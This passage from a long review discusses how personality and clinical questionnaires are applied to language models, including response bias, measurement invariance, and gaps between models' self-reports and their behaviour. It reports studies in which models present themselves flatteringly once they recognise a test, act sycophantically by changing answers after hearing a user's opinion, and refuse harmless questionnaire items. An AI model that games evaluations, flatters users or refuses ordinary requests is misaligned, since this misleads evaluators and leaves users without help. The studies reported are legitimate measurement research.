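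These results are good evidence that a capable model can play a character consistently on a questionnaire, but they don't validate the score the same model gets without a biography. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, compare the method to asking one person to take a test many times in different roles and treating the results as evidence that the test works. An actor who did this well would show an understanding of the test, but we would still know little about the actor's own personality.

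### The same question in different forms

Gupta and colleagues had ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, without personas, answer all 300 items of the IPIP-NEO with each of three prompts that other research groups had used. The first prompt offered lettered options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". The second gave numbered options and asked how much a description was like the model. The third asked for a number from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning agree.

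ChatGPT's scores on all five traits differed greatly across the three prompts, and the Llama models' scores also differed on most traits. Reversing the order of the options or the direction of the scale changed many scores again, whereas studies of people find that order doesn't affect their results. Some of this may be a failure to follow instructions. People usually expect 5 to mean strong agreement, and if a model assumed the same with the third prompt, all its answers would be scored backwards. Still, three groups of researchers had thought these prompts reasonable, and each group had used only one of them per model.

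A model can answer a questionnaire consistently over time and still change its answers when the prompt changes. *Personality testing of large language models*, a study in *Royal Society Open Science*, gave models the same questionnaires on different occasions. Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent over time than GPT-4 and Gemini, according to Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites recent work by Tosato and colleagues in which scores were unstable when researchers paraphrased the items, reordered them or added earlier conversation. Its own simulations use models with prompted personalities, and it warns that a personality that passes a questionnaire check may not last through a long interaction.

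### How the items group together

Inventories are also supposed to measure several distinct traits, and researchers check this with factor analysis. Suppose many people rate themselves as "talkative", "outgoing", "tense" and "worried". Ratings of the first two words tend to rise and fall together, as do ratings of the last two, but the two pairs are nearly unrelated. Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would produce this pattern. Here it would find two, which a psychologist would probably name extraversion and neuroticism. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. "Talkative" might have a loading of 0.7 on extraversion and almost 0 on neuroticism.

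An exploratory analysis derives the groups from the data. A confirmatory analysis starts with the expected groups and measures how well they fit the data. One common measure of fit, the CFI, has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually look for at least 0.95.

Sühr and colleagues gave the 60-item BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with 100 different personas. None of the models produced the five clean groups of items that people's answers form. Yet the items for each trait seemed to agree well with one another, as measured by Cronbach's alpha, the usual statistic for internal consistency. These are the figures with all items in one conversation:

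| Test taker | Average alpha per trait | Fit of the five-trait model (CFI) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 |

A high alpha can coexist with the wrong structure because the calculation for one trait ignores the items for all the others. For k items with an average correlation of r, and equal variances,

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

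Suppose a questionnaire has ten items each for extraversion and conscientiousness. In people, items for the same trait correlate at 0.6 and items for different traits at 0.1. In a group of models, all 20 items correlate at 0.6, perhaps because some models describe themselves more favourably than others. Alpha is 0.94 for both traits in both groups. But the people's answers have two factors and the models' answers have only one, so the two scales measure the same thing in the models.

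The human fit of 0.71 is also well below 0.95, and it comes from a different Big Five questionnaire, so poor fit alone is weak evidence that a test fails on models. A more detailed analysis gives stronger evidence. When the BFI-2's developers allowed for three narrower parts of each trait and a separate tendency to agree, the fit for people became acceptable or nearly so, but the same analysis produced no solution for the models.

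Sühr and colleagues therefore conclude that the test lacks measurement invariance between people and these models. *Position* (2025) sets out what this condition requires. The answer to an item is

answer = starting point + loading × trait + random error

Strict measurement invariance requires an item's starting point, loading and spread of errors to be the same in both groups. A weaker form requires only equal loadings. For example, a chatbot might answer 2 to "I like to go to parties" because it can't go to parties, while an equally extraverted person (if the comparison makes sense) answers 4. Their starting points would then differ. If the chatbot's answer also didn't vary with how sociable it was in other respects, the loading would be zero, and the item wouldn't measure its extraversion.

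Sühr and colleagues had worse results than Serapio-García and colleagues, although both groups used personas. They suggest that the 300-item inventory may work better than the 60-item one, or that PaLM may have been better at simulating different people.

In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) collected about 400 completed questionnaires from each of three GPT models, using varying temperatures and no personas, and compared them with the answers of 365 people. On a 60-item test of six traits, the people's answers grouped largely as expected. The answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 formed mostly arbitrary groups, and the first factor for both consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. Agreement lowers the score on every reverse-keyed item, so a habit of agreeing that varies in strength between runs could produce such a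 factor. GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied too little to analyse.

GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty, but that average alone would be misleading evidence of a safety problem. Runs with higher cruelty scores also tended to have higher scores on honesty and humility, with a correlation of 0.40, whereas in people the correlation was −0.33.

Repeated runs of one model differ only because of random sampling and the temperature setting. If GPT-4 had a single fixed personality, its runs would have no real personality differences for factor analysis to find. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which depends on whether a model is more like an individual or a population (discussed in a later section). Their results are therefore stronger evidence against treating repeated runs as a sample of people than against the idea that models have traits.

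### Differences between models

Treating each model as one test taker avoids that problem but requires many models. Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56, including GPT-5.4 and Claude models, and compared them with 20,993 people. About half of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so they could see what makes test takers differ. If people differ mainly in neuroticism, those who agree more with "I worry about things" will agree less with "I keep my cool", and the correlation between the two kinds of item will be negative. If they differ mainly in how high they tend to answer, it will be positive. Under the researchers' model, the share of the differences that comes from response bias is

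share = (1 + correlation) / 2

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 across models, so the share was 9% for people and 84% for models. Across the five traits, the share ranged from 9% to 16% for people and from 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations across models stayed positive without them.

The researchers also compared 29 scales and tasks, including measures of risk-taking. On those with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally suggest a good test. On balanced ones, consistency fell to about zero, and one alpha was −0.52. Consistency fell in the same way when models chose between gambles in which the risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B, so replacing a questionnaire with a task doesn't remove the problem.

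Serapio-García and colleagues found alphas above 0.90 on the same balanced inventory, but they measured a different kind of variation, so their results need not conflict with these findings. A model given different biographies can vary its answers coherently, while the differences between models without biographies come mostly from how they use the scale.

The percentages are ratios, so they also depend on how much the models' traits differ. If developers all train their chatbots to be similarly helpful and calm, the models' traits will vary little, and even a modest response bias will account for most of the remaining variation in their answers. Most of the 56 models were also small, with half of the open ones at or below 7.5 billion parameters. Response bias averaged 0.23 in the ten proprietary models and 0.48 in the open ones. For the average of the human answers, it was 0.09.

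Acquiescence is only part of the explanation. Sühr and colleagues suggested that models learn to agree because human raters prefer answers that agree with them, but Meyer and colleagues found that some models tended to give high ratings and others low ones, a difference they can't explain.

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero et al., 2026) tested 244 models from 49 families. The original human items did not cover the traits adequately for language models, so the researchers used adapted ones. Even with these items, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, and four of the Big Five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher. A ranking of these models by conscientiousness would look much like a ranking by one of the other traits. The models may really be alike, but even then a Big Five score is a poor way to choose between them.

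### Answers that look good

Zierahn and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and this training seemed to shift scores towards traits that people consider desirable. Newer models have such profiles too. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average BFI-44 scores from 20 runs per model:

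| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

GPT-5 scores about 1.6 human standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness. This may reflect social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the test taker look good, or GPT-5 may behave conscientiously and describe this accurately. Reverse-keyed items can't distinguish between these explanations. For example, a model whose answers are biased toward seeming calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", as a calm person would.

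A better test keeps the model and the items the same and varies how obvious it is that the items belong to a personality test. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) did this by changing the number of Big Five questions in each prompt. As the number rose, GPT-4's answers moved towards the desirable end of the scales. Given as few as five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey with over 90% accuracy. Telling models that they were taking a Big Five survey shifted their answers in the same direction, even when the prompt contained only one question.

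When a prompt contains 20 questions, they might influence one another and shift the answers. The last result came from prompts with only one question, which rules that out. The extra sentence in the prompt presumably didn't change the models' underlying traits, if they have any, so at least some of the flattering profile is a reaction to being tested. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports that the bias was stronger in the larger and more recent models of the time.

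Current models probably recognise such tests at least as easily, given how much of the BFI-44 GPT-5 had memorised, but recognising a test may not change their answers. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the 2024 experiment on current models with both new and familiar items.

Models also present themselves favourably when they answer in their own words. *Chatbots with personality?*, a November 2026 summary from Mainz University, describes a study in which Sophie Körner and colleagues asked seven models and 70 people to fill in questionnaires in German and write about their interests, their hopes and how they handle stress. Each model answered ten times and described itself fairly consistently. On the questionnaires, the models presented themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. Human raters who read only the written answers also tended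 to score the models higher on every trait, especially emotional stability.

Response bias on a rating scale can't explain readers' impressions of the texts. But the texts are self-descriptions, and people correctly identified whether a person or a model had written them 83% of the time. The raters' expectations about chatbots may therefore have affected the scores they gave. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which their developers have since replaced.

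### Refusals and other languages

Some models decline to answer questions about themselves. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) found that models refused nearly half the questions on three standard self-report tests. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 777 items from 21 questionnaires and got usable answers to 70% of them overall, from 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

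Missing answers can distort a profile because models probably don't refuse at random. Sühr and colleagues entered 3 whenever a model failed to give a valid answer, which pulls scores towards the middle. Xie and colleagues instead told the models to answer as participants in a psychological assessment, which raised the share of usable answers to 90%. The instruction raised scores by an average of 3.3% of the maximum on some subscales and lowered them by an average of 2.1% on others. They could compare only items that a model had answered both with and without the instruction, so it is unknown whether the new answers to previously refused items reflect a trait or the role.

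Translating the questionnaires into seven languages also changed some scores. On 43 of the 112 subscales, scores in at least one language differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum, or about a quarter of a point to one point on a five-point scale. The largest difference was in Arabic, where the models' answers tied self-worth more closely to God's love. The models also scored higher on extraversion in Russian and lower on optimism in Japanese and German.

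Xie and colleagues attribute such differences to the cultures reflected in each language's training text. The Arabic result fits this explanation well, but translation may account for some of the others. The researchers used machine translation and had two people check a sample. A slightly stronger word for "worried" could be enough to change a score. They assume bilingual people would answer consistently across languages but didn't test any. Giving the same translations to bilingual people would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

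Pellert and colleagues found that older models' scores could differ between languages. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, scored higher on agreeableness in English than in German. A company that tests a chatbot only in English therefore can't assume that the profile applies when people use it in other languages.

Models can also reproduce the average differences between cultures without reproducing how individuals within each culture differ. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023), GPT-4 simulated Americans and South Koreans taking a ten-item questionnaire in English or Korean. It reproduced the known differences between the two countries on all five traits. But its ratings were too high on average and varied less than people's, and the items fitted the five traits less well.

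### Questionnaires written for models

One response to these problems is to write items for language models instead of borrowing them from human questionnaires. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Contreras derived the traits from the models' answers instead of assuming the Big Five. Each of the 25 models took the questionnaire 30 times.

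The analysis found five factors, with alphas of at least 0.93. The pattern of loadings was also very stable, with a similarity of at least 0.957, where 1 is a perfect match. This structure is much clearer than most studies have found with human inventories, but the high alphas still need to be checked for response bias, like any others. The items are also more practical than questions about parties, because researchers can read a model's conversations and count how often it refuses a harmless request or adds a disclaimer.

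## Questionnaire scores compared with behaviour

Comparing models' scores on Contreras's questionnaire with their behaviour checks the questionnaire's criterion validity. Anyone who uses a questionnaire to predict a model's behaviour depends on such checks. For example, a bank might choose a chatbot because it scores low on risk-taking, or a safety team might skip slower tests because a model scores low on sexism.

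Questionnaires save less effort with models than with people, because a psychologist might have to observe a person for weeks, while a model's behaviour can be tested quickly. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected advice from 25 models on more than 2,000 dilemmas. They spent only about $1,000 on paid access to models, though they also needed hundreds of human raters.

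Even in people, questionnaires predict behaviour only modestly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which broad traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while stated intentions to perform that behaviour correlate at about 0.47. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve and you pick two people at random, the person with the higher score will also show more of the behaviour about 56% of the time with a correlation of 0.20, and about 66% of the time with 0.47.

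A questionnaire for models therefore doesn't have to predict behaviour strongly to do as well as one for people. But a study needs about 190 test takers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.20, and none of the studies below has more than 25 models.

### Personality scores and experimental tasks

*The Personality Illusion* compares 12 models' answers to the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire with their behaviour on tasks from psychology. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some brought rewards and others penalties. To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model about a moral dilemma, asked again after giving a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether it changed its answer. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations between words, how closely the model's confidence in its factual answers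 matched their accuracy, and how stable that confidence was when the model reviewed those answers.

Research on people suggests the direction of most links between traits and behaviour on tasks. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. In the models, about 24% of these links were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people. Some of the links may be real, since chance alone would make only about 5% look significant, but a forecaster wouldn't know their direction in advance.

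Larger models did somewhat better. The links between questionnaire scores and behaviour ran in the same direction as in humans 82% of the time for Qwen3 235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only the Qwen result was clearly above chance, and with 12 models, one such result could be luck.

The researchers ran each model with 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition, then checked whether its trait scores and behaviour varied together across runs. As in Peereboom and colleagues' factor analysis, these runs may not differ in personality at all, so the result is weak evidence about whether a questionnaire can distinguish a cautious model from a reckless one. Studies that compare different models provide better evidence.

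### Sexism, racism and moral advice

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compares questionnaire scores with behaviour in 17 models, using questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values. The researchers first checked reliability. Rewording the items changed most models' answers about as much as it changed people's. Reversing the order of the answer options, which hardly affects people, changed the models' answers much more. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers after the reversal and Llama 3.1 8B kept 27%, compared with about 17% expected from picking at random among the six options. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% of its answers on that questionnaire, but only 62% on the moral values one.

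Gemma 3 1B kept all its answers on the racism questionnaire when the researchers changed the punctuation at the end of the prompt, but changed all of them when the researchers reversed the order of the options, as would happen if it chose options by their position in the list.

The models' scores on different tests correlated much as people's do. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), and those that scored higher on valuing authority tended to score higher on the belief that women need men's protection (0.43). Models that scored higher on valuing fairness tended to score lower on hostility to women (−0.37). On their own, these correlations would look like good evidence of construct validity.

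The researchers then gave the models three everyday tasks: writing reference letters for men and women of various ages and occupations, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. They left out Centaur, which didn't follow the instructions well enough. For the other 16 models, every correlation between test scores and behaviour was negative or weakly positive. On sexism and racism, the models with the lowest scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters contained the most gender-stereotyped wording.

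The measures of behaviour also have problems. The score for the letters compares how often stereotyped words appear in letters about men and about women, with 1 meaning no difference. But the published list of stereotypically feminine words includes "him" and "her" and leaves out "his". A letter about a woman uses "her" in many places where a letter about a man uses "his", so even an unbiased model would probably score above 1. The models' scores ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75, so small errors could change their order.

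In the housing task, the researchers compared the average wealth and living conditions of the neighbourhoods that a model recommended to each group. Gemma 3 1B's recommendations hardly differed between groups, while Qwen 2.5 72B's showed the largest gap. A model can steer white users towards richer areas only if it has information about which areas are richer, and a very small model may lack it. Within most families, the larger models showed more bias in this task and less on the questionnaire. Size could therefore produce a negative correlation between the two measures even if neither influenced the other. Whatever the cause, a company that used the racism questionnaire to choose the least biased of these models for housing advice would have made a poor choice.

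### A questionnaire about chatbot behaviour

Questionnaires written for humans may fail because their questions cover the wrong things. Contreras tested this explanation with the 300 items written for language models. These items gave five traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (refusing ambiguous requests), boldness (giving original and opinionated answers) and verbosity (adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of more help).

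To compare questionnaire scores with behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests that invite these behaviours without requiring them, and had each of 25 models answer every request five times. Three language models rated all 2,500 answers on the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. All the columns below except reliability give correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report with human ratings | Model judges with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report with human ratings, corrected |
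|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The models' self-reports correlated with human ratings at only 0.09 on average, even though the questionnaire had high internal consistency. Human and model judges agreed with each other much more, at 0.51 on average, so the models did differ in ways observers could see.

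The last column corrects for measurement error by rearranging the earlier formula for the effect of random error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

For verbosity, the self-reports were so stable across runs that their reliability is close to 1. The human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, partly because people often disagreed about the same answer. Even a perfect questionnaire could therefore correlate with them at no more than √0.31, or about 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.40, so

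0.40 / 0.56 ≈ 0.71

Self-reported verbosity reached about 71% of the highest correlation that the ratings allowed. The 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing by 0.56 to correct for this limit widens the interval to −0.32 to 1.25, which includes zero and impossible values above 1. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to confirm a correlation of 0.40.

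Self-reported verbosity also correlated only weakly with the number of words the models wrote per answer (0.12). Its correlation with the number of unrequested offers of help, which the questionnaire also asks about, was a little higher (0.35).

Guardedness is better evidence against self-report, because people rated it most reliably. Even after correction, the correlation between self-reports and ratings is slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average. With only 25 models, any one trait could still have a weak positive correlation. For the average across all five traits, the upper end of the 95% interval is 0.18, just below the human benchmark of 0.20.

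Contreras also included items that describe a situation and offer four possible responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same tendency, with an average correlation of −0.07. The rankings therefore did not carry over from one question format to the other, even before any comparison with the models' conversations.

### Language models as judges of behaviour

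Human ratings are slow to collect, so developers often have one model grade another's answers. Contreras's results suggest that validating a questionnaire against such grades can be misleading. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's, so a researcher who had used only the judges would have concluded that the scale worked. Checking the judges against people might not have revealed the problem, because the two agreed fairly well (0.59).

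This may be because the judges and the tested models learned a similar idea of a helpful assistant. A model that describes itself in those terms may also write in a way that other models recognise as helpful, even if people don't. The correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings remained strong after Contreras adjusted for the answers' length, formatting and use of exclamation marks. Averaging several judges' ratings doesn't remove a bias they all share.

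The evidence for this bias is suggestive. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was only just statistically significant, without a correction for the other comparisons in the study. Contreras also tried a second test. If a single quality lay behind the self-reports, the judges' ratings and people's ratings, then the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least the product of the other two:

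0.53 × 0.59 ≈ 0.31

The observed 0.18 is lower, which we would expect if self-reports and judges shared something that people's ratings lacked. But with 25 models, the difference could be due to chance.

The risk also depends on what the judge has to decide. Taubenfeld and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash only to identify which of two actions a model had recommended, and it was right in all 100 cases they checked. Deciding how responsive an answer is leaves much more room for a shared bias.

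### Questions about a specific intention

Since broad traits predict single acts poorly even in people, Kocielnik and colleagues tried narrower questions. They drew on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which holds that people's intentions predict their actions, and that intentions depend on attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control. A question based on this theory asks whether you intend to turn over the cards carefully in this particular game, whereas a Big Five questionnaire might ask whether you are cautious.

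The researchers gave 11 models both kinds of question, along with tasks on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. The honesty task measured whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy and how it changed on review. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, leaving out implicit bias. For each of those tasks, the best Big Five trait correlated at only 0.06 or 0.07. Across 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three Big Five correlations were statistically significant, which is no more than chance would produce, and only one of the three was in the expected direction.

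The 0.40 is close to the human figure for intentions, but the human figure compares people with one another. The 0.40 measures how each model's answers and behaviour changed together when the researchers varied the temperature, system prompt, random seed and questionnaire version.

They then put the questions and the task in separate conversations, which is closer to how a company would use a questionnaire. The first two columns below show how well the answers predicted behaviour, and the last shows how similar the behaviour was in the two designs.

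| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Similarity of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The link between questionnaire scores and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy. Each model had answered two versions of the questionnaire, one about relying on its own judgement and the other about deferring to others when unsure. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy after rating it, without being asked to. So when the questionnaire and the behaviour test were in the same conversation, the questionnaire partly produced the behaviour it seemed to predict.

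The correlation between self-reported honesty and honest behaviour mostly held when the two were measured in separate conversations, which is some of the best evidence that a model's self-report can predict its behaviour. Across all four tasks combined, however, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive correlation. For Qwen3 235B, the combined correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

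For implicit bias, the link remained but in the opposite direction to the one expected, with stronger intentions to avoid bias going with more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose biases persist or grow when they try to suppress them. The scoring may offer a simpler explanation. One version of the questionnaire asked about avoiding bias and the other about following intuition, and the researchers reversed the sign of the behaviour score where needed so that a higher score always meant following the stated policy.

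Suppose a model's bias is always 0.3, and it rates its intention to avoid bias at 5 and its intention to follow intuition at 2. Its behaviour scores are −0.3 for the version about avoiding bias and +0.3 for the version about following intuition. The higher rating goes with the lower score, which gives a perfect negative correlation even though the model's bias never changed. This would also explain why the behaviour scores were almost identical in the two designs.

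Kocielnik and colleagues add that differences between models' self-reports are associated with differences in their behaviour, which would make the questions useful for choosing a model. Contreras's results, from more than twice as many models, suggest otherwise, but the questionnaire in that study was less closely related to the tasks. Giving task-specific questions to Contreras's 25 models would help explain the disagreement.

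### Scenarios matched to the questions

Taubenfeld and colleagues matched the questions to the behaviour even more closely. They took statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness and reworded them as advice. For example, a statement about trying to see things from another person's side when upset became a recommendation to do so. They then used a language model to turn each statement into situational judgement tests, realistic dilemmas with two possible actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it.

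Three people checked each dilemma, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed that the actions fitted the statement in the intended way. To check that the raters were paying attention, the researchers paired 100 dilemmas with the wrong statements. The raters rejected 87% of these, compared with 8% of the ordinary ones. A poor match between statements and dilemmas therefore can't easily explain the results.

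All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas that divided people. In one dilemma on which people agreed, a user had five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human raters preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking the trip.

The models' self-ratings for impulsiveness contradict their choices less than they seem to. A person can believe in thinking before acting and still prefer the quick option in 55% of dilemmas that have no obvious answer. A rating from 1 to 7 and a percentage of choices don't share a midpoint, and the researchers didn't test whether people's own ratings would have predicted their choices. They also told the models to recommend exactly one action in at most two sentences, so the models couldn't suggest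 a compromise. Comparing how the models rank on each measure gives better evidence, because it doesn't depend on a common scale. Self-ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in their advice.

Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, started from tasks that do reflect personality in people. They kept 11 tasks in which people's decisions correlated with their own questionnaire answers, at between 0.21 and 0.54. In each task, the test taker gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains the choice. GPT-5.4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for the relevant trait, and its scores were within one point of the human raters' in 98.5% of the cases checked. The researchers then adjusted the scores to match the distribution of human questionnaire scores and calculated

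gap = average over the five traits of (self-report − behaviour)²

The gap between questionnaire scores and behaviour was 0.445 for people. Among the 14 models, it was 0.283 for GPT-4o, 0.505 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.834 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.170 for MiniMax-M2.5. GLM-5's questionnaire score for neuroticism was 1.08, but its decisions scored 3.39. Because the formula squares differences, neuroticism alone accounts for about 60% of GLM-5's gap of 1.789.

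A small gap isn't always a sign of consistency. Qwen3-1.7B had the smallest gap, at 0.189, because most of its scores on both measures were near the middle of the scale. A model that gives itself extreme ratings tends to have a large gap, even if its ratings correctly place it above or below other models.

Correlations across the 14 models avoid this problem. Calculated from the published averages, they range from about −0.42 for neuroticism to 0.45 for conscientiousness, with a mean close to zero. There are too few models to say much about any one trait, but the mean is similar to what Contreras found with different traits and tasks, and with human raters.

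### Why self-reports and behaviour differ

The traits in Contreras's questionnaire came from the models' own answers, and observers could see differences between models on most of them. The questionnaire should therefore have done much better if the only problem were that human traits don't suit language models. But Contreras chose the 20 requests from an earlier pool before settling on the final traits, so some requests may have given the models little chance to show a given trait. More requests per trait would make this a stronger test.

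The level of detail in the questions matters, since specific questions predicted behaviour within a conversation and Big Five scores didn't. But detail isn't enough. Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas closely matched their statements, and the specific questions about sycophancy stopped predicting behaviour once they were asked in a different conversation.

Missing context can explain that loss, because a model has no access to the questionnaire in a new conversation. Including the questionnaire there doesn't solve the forecasting problem, because it can change what the model does. Yang and colleagues used this effect by telling models to recall their personality, work out which traits the situation involved and plan a consistent action, which reduced the average gap by 21%. In a comparison on seven models, a simple reminder of the assigned personality produced about four fifths of the improvement.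 These prompts made behaviour fit the self-description better, but they didn't make the original questionnaire a better predictor of what a model does without them.

The remaining explanation is that training affects how models describe themselves separately from how they act. *The Personality Illusion* compares six models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After training, the models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their scores varied less between runs. If this training rewards calm and helpful self-descriptions, it would not necessarily change decisions in a card game by the same amount.

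Experiments with assigned personalities support this explanation. In *The Personality Illusion*, telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on sycophancy. In 12 of the 14 models that Yang and colleagues tested, self-reports followed an assigned personality more closely than decisions did. Kocielnik and colleagues found that assigned personalities made self-reports more stable across conversations, but didn't restore the link with behaviour in any of the nine models that lacked it.

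But these experiments changed the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about training. A more direct test would be to train some copies of a model only on descriptions of themselves as cautious, and other copies only on examples of cautious decisions. If the first group's decisions and the second group's self-descriptions stayed the same, training could change either one without the other. If both changed together, there would have to be another explanation, perhaps the form of the questions or how researchers measure behaviour.

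## Clinical scales, therapy-style interviews and the question of who is answering

A model's description of itself can also change within a single conversation, with no further training. This is easy to see with clinical scales, the questionnaires doctors and psychologists use to screen people for conditions such as anxiety and depression. Some researchers put a frightening text before the questions and see how the answers change. Others ask the model to play the client in a course of therapy and then give it the scales.

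### Anxious texts and calming texts

In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) studied the six models whose answers to a 21-statement anxiety questionnaire had stayed fairly stable after rewording and reordering. Each statement, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", has four possible answers, from "almost never" to "almost always". GPT-3 and Falcon-40B-Instruct, the only two of the six not trained on human ratings, scored higher than people.

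The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write short texts about things that made them anxious, then put one of these before each statement. As a control, they used neutral texts about facts, such as the invention of the chocolate chip cookie. All six models scored higher after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones. The anxious texts also raised scores compared with no text, except for GPT-3 and Falcon, whose scores had started high.

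The next test was whether anxious texts also made models more biased. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say who wasn't comfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information. After adjusting for the anxiety score, the researchers estimated these effects on the odds of a biased answer:

- an anxious text: e^0.62, or about 1.9 times the odds with no text
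- a neutral text: e^0.71, or about 2.0 times
- each extra unit of anxiety score: e^0.08, or about 1.08 times

A paragraph about cookies therefore increased bias about as much as a paragraph about fear, and the anxiety score added little. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that asking for a fact may have prompted the models to show what they know. The scoring makes this more plausible, because naming either person counts as biased, even the grandson, so the test partly measures willingness to guess. The experiment is good evidence that earlier text affects later answers, but weak evidence that anxiety in particular causes bias.

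*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) tested whether relaxation exercises could lower GPT-4's score on a questionnaire about current anxiety after distressing stories had raised it. On a scale from 20 to 80, GPT-4 averaged 30.8 with no other text, 67.8 after first-person stories of events such as a car accident or an ambush, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the story. Neutral texts raised the score less than the stories did and lowered it less than the exercises did, so the emotional content mattered. But the researchers didn't measure bias or the quality of later answers, so the study doesn't show whether calming prompts improve anything except the score.

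It is also unclear whose anxiety GPT-4 was rating. If you read a soldier's account of an ambush and then had to rate the statement "I am tense", you might well answer for the soldier. The instructions were to rate GPT-4's "current state", but the story was the only description of anyone's state in the prompt. Researchers could ask the model to rate the narrator and itself separately. If the two ratings always matched, the questionnaire would probably be measuring how well the model understood the story.

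### Three chatbots in therapy

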